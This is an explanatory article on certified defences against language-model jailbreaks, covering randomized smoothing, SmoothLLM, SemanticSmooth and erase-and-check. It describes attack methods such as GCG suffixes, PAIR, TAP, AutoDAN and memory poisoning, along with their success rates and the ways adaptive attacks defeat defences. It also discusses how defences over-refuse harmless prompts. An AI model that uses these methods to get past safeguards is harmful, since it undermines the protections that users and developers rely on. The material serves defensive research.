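# Defending language models against jailbreaks with noise-augmented alignment and provable bounds

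## Jailbreaks, random noise and what a provable bound says

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Researchers test most defences by collecting attacks, running them against the defended model and counting how many still work. Randomized smoothing instead runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and decides the result by vote. With suitable noise, a small edit to the prompt can affect only a limited share of the copies, so it is sometimes possible to prove that no edit below a certain size can change the result. Developers can also train the model on altered prompts to make its votes more reliable. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, call this training step noise-augmented alignment tuning and combine it with a vote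 over copies in which some words are hidden.

### Safety training and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This procedure doesn't distinguish harmless text, such as a bread recipe, from harmful text, such as instructions for making poison, and the internet text that models are trained on contains both.

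Developers add the distinction afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on sample requests paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) also includes in a model's "alignment" the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and guardrails, which block unwanted output. As a result, a public chatbot will normally decline an outright request for bomb-making instructions.

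Training only makes the tokens of a refusal likely, so an attacker needs a wording that makes the model more likely to start by complying than by refusing. In a hosted chatbot, the attacker can usually control only the wording of their message.

### Optimised strings and fluent rewritings

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for such wordings. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a short string of tokens to the unchanged harmful request. The program adjusts this suffix to raise the probability that the answer will open with an affirmative phrase, because a model that starts that way tends to go on to comply. In each round, the program uses gradients (the rates at which this probability responds to changes in the input) to choose promising replacements for individual tokens,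 tries a batch of them and keeps the best. A standard run takes 500 rounds of 512 trials, about 256,000 queries, and produces a suffix of about 20 tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, but Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights they did not have. Success rates on the 2023 models were up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% for Claude.

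Other attacks rephrase the whole request. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduce PAIR, a method that uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a classifier judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the attacking model receives the answer and the score and writes a new prompt. The prompts are ordinary prose that uses role-play, appeals to authority or logical argument. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of test requests against the open model Vicuna and 48% against GPT-4, but on 4% or fewer against Llama-2 and two early Claude models.

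Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. It branches into several rewritings at each step and discards the unpromising ones before the target ever sees them. On a set of harmful requests already used in earlier work, TAP succeeded on 90% of them against GPT-4 with about 29 queries each, where the best earlier method managed 60%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. A genetic algorithm recombines their sentences and words, keeps the variants that score best, and places the resulting passage alongside the request. (A separate method of the same name, in *AutoDAN* (2023), uses gradients to build readable prompts.)

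Researchers do not agree on how to sort these attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) group PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as "token-level" attacks and reserve "semantic" for fluent prompts that contain no compact part whose removal would neutralise them. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR's prompts as semantic. Their grouping is more useful for a provable bound, because a limit on the number of edits treats GCG and PAIR very differently. A GCG suffix adds perhaps 20 tokens to an otherwise untouched request, while a rewriting by PAIR or TAP can replace nearly every token in it.

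### Tests and certificates

Defences are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and answers, then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority view. They chose Llama Guard, an open classifier of harmful text, because it wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless cases, but it also missed 47% of the jailbreaks that the experts had identified. A low attack success rate may therefore be partly due to the judge missing successful jailbreaks.

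Even with a perfect judge, the rate covers only the attacks somebody tried. For example, a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts stops GCG almost entirely. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG's suffixes scored above 1,000. Liu and colleagues then produced fluent jailbreaks that passed such filters, because a jailbreak doesn't need high perplexity to work.

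The same thing had already happened with image classifiers, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

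Attacks can expose a system's weaknesses, but a failed attack proves very little about its robustness. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks can only give an upper bound on worst-case robustness. They ran a strong optimiser, limited to suffixes of 20 tokens, against safety detectors defended with random noise, and the detectors held in more than 60% of cases. Yet 20 tokens are more than enough for a plain-English sentence telling the model not to answer, which can switch a detector's verdict from harmful to safe. Chen and colleagues conclude that successful attacks may well have existed and that the randomness kept the optimiser from finding them.

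A certificate supplies the missing lower bound. It is a proof that the decision on one given input cannot change under any alteration within a defined set. Take a harmful request x that the defended system refuses, and let the set contain every prompt that differs from x in at most R tokens. Writing G for the system's decision, the certificate establishes that

G(x′) = G(x) for every x′ in the set.

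The bound holds whether the attacker found x′ with gradients, with a genetic algorithm or by hand. Brute-force testing could not give the same assurance, because replacing just two tokens in a 50-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allows more than a trillion variants.

A certificate proves only that a decision is stable, and a wrong decision can be stable too. Cheng and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the fraction of inputs on which the decision is correct and the certificate holds. The certificate also covers only a defined set of changes to the prompt. If R is 2 and a fluent rewriting changes 40 tokens, the proof doesn't apply to that prompt, and the system is only as safe as it would have been without the proof. Pratap and colleagues make the same point about several published defences whose guarantees depend on where in the prompt the attack appears.

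### Randomized smoothing on images

Randomized smoothing came out of the same effort to defend image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small to see. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then derived its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The procedure treats the image as a list of pixel values and adds to each an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, then labels the noisy image. The procedure repeats these steps many times and returns the most frequent label. The base classifier, the noise and the voting rule together form the smoothed model.

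Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain the intuition for why the vote is stable. A small change to an image can alter a single classification arbitrarily, but the vote depends on a cloud of points around the image. If the attacker moves the image by a distance much smaller than σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The base classifier treats the shared points identically, so the vote changes little.

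Cohen and colleagues turned the intuition into a number. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No displacement shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the smoothed model's answer. This R is the certified radius. It is an ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28.

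Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof starts from the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. With two labels, that classifier gives the winning label to the noisy copies whose likelihood falls by the largest factor when the attacker shifts the image. After a shift of length d, the winning label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts positions back into probabilities. Every real classifier with the same vote does at least this well. In the example, a shift of 0.3 cannot push the share below about 0.75, and the share cannot fall to one half, where the majority is lost, until the shift reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger one can be certified from the vote shares alone.

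The radius depends heavily on how well the base classifier handles noise. With σ at 0.5, R is about 1.16 when pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, but only 0.13 when pA is 0.6 and pB is 0.4. More noise also enlarges the radius, but only if pA stays high, and a classifier makes more mistakes on noisier inputs. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The model tuned for the larger radius was also less accurate on unattacked photographs, at 44% against 67%. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

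The theorem assumes nothing about the inner workings of the base classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for other methods of proof. In practice, the defender can't compute pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound in the formula. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

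### From pixels to words

The Gaussian formula does not carry over to prompts. Adding 0.3 to a pixel value gives another pixel value, but a token is an entry in a list, and adding 0.3 to its position does not give another token. Even the next entry may be an unrelated word. Small changes also alter meaning far more easily in text than in images. A dog in a photograph is still recognisable under a good deal of speckle, but swapping "prevent" for "cause" in a question about food poisoning reverses the question. Noise that replaces words carelessly could destroy the content a model needs to recognise a harmful request. In their work on models that accept pictures together with text, Seferis and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise only to the picture, and left changes to characters and words for later research.

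However, smoothing does not require Gaussian noise on continuous data, which is only one case of the general method in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). For text, the defender can hide or replace randomly chosen tokens and measure the size of the attacker's change by the number of tokens edited. The output must be adapted too, because a vote requires a small set of possible decisions and a language model produces free text. Seferis and colleagues use a second model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. This gives the vote two options, but it also makes the guarantee depend on a judgement that is much less clear-cut than an image label. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against machine learning, argues more broadly that language models have no single well-defined task to secure, which makes both the problem and any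 progress on it harder to define.

Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that hardly anyone used the best defences against adversarial images, including certified ones, because they needed too much computation, made the models less accurate and usually covered only a narrow class of attacks. A smoothed language model could also go largely unused. Whether it is worth using depends on what the proof guarantees, which assumptions it needs, and how much attackers can achieve once they know how the defence works.

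## Deciding what the bound should cover

Before calculating a certificate, the developer has to specify which changes to the prompt it covers, which decision must stay the same, and what share of the altered copies must lead to a refusal. Published radii are hard to compare because these choices differ. A radius of five may mean five tokens or five characters, and the guarantee may apply to the model's answer or only to a filter in front of the model.

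### The changes an attacker may make

For text, the simplest set to cover contains every prompt that an attacker can produce by replacing at most r tokens of the original request. The distance between two prompts, written ℓ0, is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. If each word is one token, "Tell me how to build a bomb" is at distance one from "Tell me how to make a bomb", and "Show me how to build a bomb" is at distance two. The attacker can replace the tokens at any positions with any others, so the set also contains a lot of nonsense.

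This distance handles insertions badly. If the attacker writes "Please" in front of the request, every word of the request moves one place to the right and almost no position still matches. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but the distance in their theorem counts only positions where the tokens differ, so the proof covers only substitutions. Chen and colleagues list insertions and deletions among the attacks their certificates leave out. They suggest that covering these edits may require noise that inserts and deletes tokens at random.

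The developer must also decide which tokens to assume the attacker can change. Cheng and colleagues split the input into a fixed template, which holds the system prompt and formatting markers, and an editable part, which holds the user's message. This split is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, where the application supplies the template. It is less safe for an assistant that reads web pages or stores notes, because an attacker can plant text in them. If the developer treats a retrieved page as part of the template, the proof doesn't apply to an attack hidden in that page.

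In a second kind of set, the attacker can't change the request but can add a suffix of limited length, as GCG does. The proof has to hold for every length up to the limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that deletes the last two tokens of each prompt. This removes a two-token suffix, but if the suffix is only one token long, it also deletes the last token of the request.

Their own suffix experiment uses a more complicated set. They keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, append 20 repetitions of a padding string, and apply noise to everything after the tenth token, because a defender can't know where an attacker's suffix begins. The radius counts substitutions inside that padded region, so their figure of 6.41 for one detector does not mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

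Developers can also state the bound as a number of changed characters. SmoothLLM, as *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it, alters random characters in each copy of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once k or more of its characters change, so it covers attacks with that property rather than a defined set of edits. Chen and colleagues' certificate for the same kind of noise doesn't need this assumption and covers a given number of character substitutions.

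There is no simple conversion between the number of characters changed and the number of tokens changed. Writing "b0mb" for "bomb" changes one character, but the program that splits text into tokens may break the new spelling into several pieces and shift every token after it. Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space can produce a very different sequence of tokens.

The last option is to measure displacement in embedding space. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. A developer could add Gaussian noise to these numbers and reuse the formula for images. However, someone who types a message can only change an embedding by replacing one token with another. If the closest alternative to "make" lies at a distance of 1.0 and the certified radius is 0.64, the certificate covers no change to that word.

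The table applies the four kinds of set to the same request.

| What the attacker sends | Up to 2 token substitutions | Suffix of up to 20 tokens | Up to 2 character substitutions | Small shift of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how to build a bomb" | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside only if the embeddings of "make" and "build" are close enough |
| "Tell me how to make a b0mb" | Depends on how the text splits into tokens | Outside | Inside | Depends on how the text splits into tokens |
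| The request plus a 20-token GCG suffix | Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| "Please tell me how to make a bomb" | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A rewriting by PAIR as a scene in a thriller | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A conversation that approaches the subject over several messages | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Increasing r would not add the thriller scene to the set. If the attacker could replace all seven tokens, the set would contain every seven-token prompt, including "What is the capital city of France". A certificate of refusal would then require the system to refuse all of them.

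Attacks spread across a conversation fall outside the bound because no single message needs to resemble the harmful request. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 116 published jailbreak methods, several of which work this way. Jigsaw Puzzles splits a harmful query into pieces across several turns and then reconstructs it. MINJA plants text in an assistant's stored memory, and the text takes effect when the assistant retrieves it in a later interaction. ArtPrompt uses a single message but draws the sensitive word as a picture in keyboard characters, which takes far more than a few edits.

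### Detector, first word or whole answer

Chen and colleagues describe three decisions that a certificate could protect. The first is whether a detector, a separate model that reads the prompt, classifies it as harmful. Their detectors are ordinary language models instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and to answer "safe" in unclear cases. The smoothed detector averages these verdicts over many noisy copies of the prompt, and the system refuses if the average exceeds the voting threshold τ. The certificate proves that the average stays above τ for every prompt in the set.

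The second possibility is to certify the first word of the model's answer. Many attacks try to make the model begin with "Sure", so a proof that it won't would stop them. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the most likely next token always has a probability of at least 1/V, so "Sure" can only be ruled out as the most likely opening if its probability is below 1/V. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the proof must show that the combined probability of all other openings stays above 1 − 1/32,000, or about 99.997%. Even then, an attacker can aim for a different opening, such as "Here is".

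The third possibility is closest to what a developer wants. The model answers each noisy copy in full, a judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the certificate gives a minimum share of safe answers. The same method could in principle certify correct code or mathematics, since the judge can check for any property. However, any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the certificate.

Chen and colleagues certify only the detector, because the guaranteed share of correct decisions falls quickly with each edit. Suppose the noise hides each token independently with probability 0.25, and the attacker has replaced two tokens. The noise hides both replacements in 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of the copies. Only those copies are certain to look like copies of the original request. In the worst case, the model gets all the others wrong, even if it handles every copy of the original correctly.

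A guarantee of 6.25% is far below the 99.997% needed for the first word, and for whole answers it would allow more than nine in ten to be harmful. A detector can still use it, because the developer chooses what share of copies must be flagged before the system refuses. If that share is 1%, a guarantee of 6.25% is more than enough. Chen and colleagues call this an ad hoc workaround and expect that better bounds will need extra assumptions about the network.

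The certificate of Cheng and colleagues also resembles a certificate for a detector more than one for free text. They derive labels of refusal or compliance from the tuned language model and take a majority vote over them.

A certified detector does not make the model itself safer, so the model's ordinary safety training is the only protection against prompts the detector lets through. But a detector that stops a prompt at the start prevents everything that would have followed, which a check on the final answer cannot do. Mia and colleagues found that an assistant's planning, memory and use of tools can remain unsafe even when a filter blocks its final response. A detector that reads only the user's message will still miss harmful instructions that reach the assistant later through a tool or a stored note.

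### How many flagged copies should lead to a refusal

Under majority voting τ is one half, so the system refuses a prompt if the detector flags more than half of its copies. An occasional false alarm on a copy of a harmless prompt then has no effect. But the certificate covers little unless the noise is heavy. For two replaced tokens to both stay hidden in more than half of the copies, the defence has to hide each token with a probability above 0.71. A typical copy of "Tell me how to make a bomb" would then show only two of its seven words, and the detector would still have to recognise that copy as harmful.

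The alternative is to refuse when a small share of copies raises the alarm. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, or 46 copies in a million. To find this value, they ran their detectors on 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. When none of the 100,000 copies triggered the detector, they could say with 99% confidence that the true rate of false alarms for that prompt was below

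1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000046.

They then used this limit as the threshold τ for harmful requests. Their results depend almost completely on this threshold. In the configurations they rechecked, raising τ to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

The low threshold makes the system much more sensitive to false alarms. If the detector flags one in 1,000 copies of a harmless question, a majority vote would allow the question, but Chen and colleagues' system would refuse it because that rate is more than 20 times their threshold. They tested for such refusals only on the prompts they had used to choose the threshold, and they acknowledge that this gives no independent estimate of how often the system would refuse harmless prompts.

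Applying the rule to live prompts would also take a lot of computation. If an attacker pushed the share of flagged copies down to just above 46 in a million, the system would have to check about 100,000 noisy copies to have a 99% chance of even one alarm. A detector run on a single copy would almost always miss the attack.

Erase-and-check, an earlier method that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the lowest possible threshold. It deletes tokens from the prompt in various ways and refuses if the detector flags any of the shortened versions. To defend against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system can check the full prompt and the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. One of these versions is the original harmful request, so if the detector flags that request, the system refuses whichever suffix within the limit the attacker adds.

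The proof is simple, but the same rule refuses "Tell me how to make a bomb shelter", because deleting the last word leaves a harmful request. Checking more versions of a prompt also makes a false refusal more likely. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, the rule would wrongly refuse about 19% of harmless prompts when checking 21 versions of each.

### The ceiling set by meaning

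A larger certified radius is nearly always better for images, but not for text. Changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so the two prompts are at distance one. If the system is certified to refuse every prompt within one edit of the bomb request, it must also refuse the cake request. If the aim is to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, any radius above zero is wrong here.

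Counting characters doesn't avoid the problem, since one substitution turns "bomb" into "comb". Restricting the attacker to a suffix doesn't avoid it either, since, as Chen and colleagues point out, adding the four words "Do not answer this" is enough to make the request arguably harmless. Testing on ordinary harmless prompts may not reveal these errors, because few such prompts are within an edit or two of a request that the developer has certified.

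Chen and colleagues estimated how many token edits a certificate could cover before those edits could change whether a request is harmful. For each harmful request, they defined K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before the text no longer supports a harmful reading. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, and removing both makes it harmless, K is two. An ideal reader would change their verdict after those K edits, so no correct radius can exceed K − 1.

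The researchers marked these tokens in 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. K − 1 averaged 2.12 tokens, and the ceiling was 4.04 when counted in characters. They made one estimate per request, without independent annotators, so it is unknown how much the figure would vary between readers.

The true ceiling may well be lower than 2.12, because the definition covers removing information, but an attacker can also substitute new information. Chen and colleagues report that their software, while trying to repair a noisy prompt, changed "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network". That single edit made the request harmless, whereas a reader might still have suspected the original meaning if "hack" had only been blanked out.

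Repeating a request can raise its ceiling. When Chen and colleagues wrote each request five times in a row, they multiplied K by five, which raised the average ceiling to 14.6. An attacker would have to alter every repetition to remove the harmful meaning. Extra length may not raise the ceiling of an ordinary long prompt, because a single sentence may contain all the harmful content.

The ceiling limits how far a correct detector can be certified, but a detector that makes mistakes can exceed it. One detector that Chen and colleagues tested, which used GPT-4o to fill in the hidden words, reached an average radius of 2.76. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after someone has changed the words that made it harmful. If their estimate of K is right, the certificate proves that this detector refuses some prompts that no longer have a harmful meaning.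 A developer might accept refusals of garbled text that no real user would send, but requests about cakes and logging in are normal.

### A certified request and a received prompt

The developer computes a certificate around a known harmful request x that covers every prompt x′ within R edits of x. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes an earlier certificate similarly, as a guarantee that an attack up to a certain strength can't get harmful prompts mislabelled as safe. Such a certificate requires someone to know beforehand which prompts are harmful.

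A deployed system receives only x′. It has no access to the request the attacker started from, if there was an attacker, so it cannot count the edits and compare them with R. It could compute a new certificate around x′, but that would show only that prompts near x′ get the same decision. Suppose the system accepts a message and certifies its decision at radius two. The system would then also accept every prompt within two edits of the message, so the message cannot be within two edits of anything it refuses. The message could still be a jailbreak that differs from a refused request in 40 tokens, or one based on a request that the system wrongly accepts.

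Harmless messages can also fail this test. If the system refuses the bomb request, it cannot certify its acceptance of the cake request at radius one, because the two prompts are one edit apart. A missing certificate therefore does not indicate an attack. Cheng and colleagues' procedure for running their defence returns a decision and a radius for every prompt, and a user could easily mistake the radius for a safety rating.

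A developer can report a result for a test set. Cheng and colleagues measure certified accuracy on requests that they already know the system should refuse. If a system achieved 90% at radius two on 50 such requests, the developer would have a proof for 45 of them and their variants within two edits, but no proof at that radius for the other five. For other requests, the figure is only a reason to expect similar behaviour, and only if they resemble those in the test set. Attackers choose their own requests and can look for one that the detector misses.

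Developers can extend the test set with known jailbreaks. The thriller scene lies outside every useful set around "Tell me how to make a bomb", but if the detector classifies the scene as harmful, the developer can compute a separate certificate around it. That certificate would cover small edits to the scene, and a newly written scene would need its own.

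## Choosing the noise

Noise has to remove the attacker's changes from enough copies of a prompt while leaving the model enough text to judge. For a worst-case proof, some noisy copies of the attacked prompt must be identical to noisy copies of the original request, because the model is certain to treat identical text the same way. The developer must also be able to calculate how often this happens. Several kinds of noise break known attacks without producing any identical copies, so good test results do not mean that such a proof is possible.

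### Random characters

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SMOOTHLLM* that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing between 5% and 20% of a suffix's characters at least halved the attack's success rate in nearly every setting they tried. Their defence, SmoothLLM, exploits this by randomly changing characters throughout every user message, so it doesn't need to detect or locate a suffix.

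The developer chooses a percentage q and one of three operations. "Tell me how to make a bomb" has 26 characters, so q = 10% affects two of them.

- Insert adds a random character after each chosen position: "Tell me how7 to make a bo%mb".
- Swap replaces each chosen character with a random one: "Tell me h#w to make a bo7b".
- Patch replaces a run of neighbouring characters: "Tell me how to mQ4e a bomb".

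The defence then works as follows:

1. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and alters each one independently.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise it is "no jailbreak".
5. SmoothLLM returns one answer, chosen at random from those that agree with the vote.

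SmoothLLM does not itself refuse prompts. If most copies of a prompt produce harmful answers, the user receives one of those answers. A user who asks a harmless question always receives an answer to a damaged version of it.

In the original tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against undefended Vicuna and on about half against Llama-2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. At q = 10%, just two copies with swaps reduced the rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama-2, because a harmful answer gets through only if both copies produce one.

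PAIR's fluent prompts were harder to disrupt than GCG's. With ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter was as good as SmoothLLM against GCG but left PAIR's success rate at 81% on Vicuna and 43% on GPT-4.

The headline figures need some caution because Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of N and q for their main comparison and plotted the best. They also counted a GCG attack as successful whenever the answer lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". At q = 20%, Llama-2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which they counted as a jailbreak. The same rule would count a harmful answer containing "As an AI" as a refusal.

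Llama-2's confused reply shows that noise can destroy the request along with the attack. If each character has a 5% chance of being swapped, a five-letter word stays intact about 77% of the time, compared with 33% at a 20% chance. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, swaps at q = 5% with 20 copies lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 64.3%. Patches, which leave most words untouched, lowered it to 70.3%.

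Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this loss with a variant that records a jailbreak only if every copy produces one. Otherwise, the vote is "no jailbreak" and the model answers the original prompt. They report that this preserved performance on harmless instructions and blocked attacks about as well as before. However, the rule as printed doesn't fit that result, because when noise breaks a GCG suffix, the vote is "no jailbreak" and the model answers the original prompt, which still contains the working suffix. A developer should check the code before adopting this variant.

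SmoothLLM usually leaves most of a suffix in place. The attacked prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 96 belonged to the suffix. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters, so every copy of a prompt this long still contains at least 80 characters of the attack. None of these copies can be identical to a copy of the original request, so SmoothLLM's formula relies on the assumption that a suffix fails once enough of its characters change. If the attacker changes only a few characters, the swaps overwrite all of them in some copies, and Chen and colleagues use this to certify a worst-case bound for character swaps.

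### Hidden and replaced tokens

Noise on whole tokens makes it easier to see how identical copies arise. Suppose the attacker changes "make" to "build" in the bomb request. If the noise hides the fifth word, both prompts become "Tell me how to ___ a bomb", so the model receives the same input either way. The hidden word leaves a gap, which keeps the remaining words in their original positions.

The noise is as likely to hide useful words as the attacker's. Suppose a request looks harmful only when both "make" and "bomb" are visible. If the noise hides each word with probability 0.25, both remain in 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the copies. If the probability is 0.7, both remain in only 9%.

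Some defences replace words in a prompt with a special mask symbol. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* that masking words may destroy the prompt's meaning. The symbol itself can also confuse a chat model. BERT, an older language model, learned to handle it because it was trained largely to guess masked words. A chat model is trained mainly to predict the next token of ordinary text, where the symbol is rare. It may take the symbol for a blank in a form or a placeholder in a program, and ask for the missing word instead of refusing a harmful request.

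Deleting the token avoids the unfamiliar symbol but leaves no sign that anything is missing, so a model trained on complete sentences is unlikely to detect the gap. Deleting "not" from "Which mushrooms are not safe to eat", for example, reverses the question. Deletion also moves every later word forward, which makes it less suitable against substitutions but useful against insertions. If the noise deletes a word the attacker added, it restores the original request exactly.

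Replacing tokens at random keeps the prompt the same length but adds false information, as in "Tell me how to purple a bomb". It may also put a harmful word into a harmless prompt. A prompt with random replacements is the same as a masked prompt in which random tokens fill the gaps, so a bound that holds for masking also holds for replacement at the same rate. However, replacement gives the model less information than masking does, because the model can't tell which words are original.

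By the same reasoning, the developer can also repair the copies. The proof assumes nothing about the base model, which includes every step applied to a copy after the noise hides the tokens. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o detector can therefore fill in the hidden words before judging the prompt, and Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, as its name indicates, also adds a repair step. The developer can also block the model's attention to hidden tokens instead of replacing them with a symbol, or train the model on incomplete prompts.

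### Rewriting by a language model

Ji and colleagues rewrite the prompt instead of damaging it at random. In their defence, SemanticSmooth, a language model makes each copy of the prompt by applying one of seven transformations. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs into the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarise it, paraphrase it or reformat it with headings and lists. The model samples its wording at random, so the same transformation can give different results. Like SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth then takes a majority vote over the answers and returns one that agrees with it.

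The transformations suit different prompts. Spelling correction turned one GCG suffix into a readable sentence about proxies, dice and quips, but it changes little in a PAIR prompt, which rarely contains errors. A summary may remove the fictional story that makes a PAIR prompt work, but in one published example, the summary of a prompt about mail fraud kept both the story and the instruction to begin with "Sure".

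Harmless prompts can also lose details. The summary of a request for a film review dropped the requirement to write in English. The past-tense version began "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer an instruction.

SemanticSmooth therefore uses a small network that reads the prompt and gives each of the seven transformations a probability of being chosen. During training, the network is rewarded when the model refuses an attack or answers a harmless prompt correctly, and penalised when the model does the opposite. Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a test of instruction-following. After training, it favoured summaries and reformatting for attacks, and changes of spelling and tense for harmless prompts.

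The table gives their results on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to harmless prompts over those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
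| SemanticSmooth with the learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% |

SemanticSmooth preserved the quality of harmless answers far better than the two other defences, though it stopped fewer attacks than erase-and-check. It did less well when attacks could optimise their prompts against the defended model. PAIR then succeeded on 34% of requests and AutoDAN on 42%. The figures in the table describe only the 2024 version of *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) changed the tests for the conference version, which also covers hand-written jailbreaks and an attack called PromptRS.

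Rewriting can also preserve an attack in a new form. Ji and colleagues examined 100 GCG prompts after Vicuna had paraphrased them, and sorted 83 into familiar jailbreak strategies, such as role-play or a demand for computer code. The paraphrases had turned much of the gibberish into readable instructions. But paraphrasing every copy reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so the instructions seem to have been much less effective than the gibberish.

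It is hard to bound what an attacker can achieve against a rewriting model, because the model's output depends on the meaning of the attacker's words. Masking ignores meaning, so it hides an edited token as often as it would have hidden the original. With a rewriting model, a single edit could change every paraphrase, and the attacker could add an instruction to copy a certain passage unchanged. In the worst case, the rewritten copies of the original and edited prompts have nothing in common. The network trained to choose the type of rewrite is another target, since some wordings may lead it to select a spelling correction when a summary would have removed the attack.

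A developer could compare many rewritings of one attacked prompt with rewritings of the original request, but a proof has to cover every prompt in the set. Hiding random tokens before the rewriting would make such a proof possible, because the rewriting model would then count as part of the base model. The bound would come entirely from the hidden tokens and would cover only a limited number of token edits.

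### Noise on the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) introduces RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation), a defence that adds noise after the model has converted the tokens into embeddings. The researchers expected a slightly shifted embedding to preserve more meaning than a damaged word.

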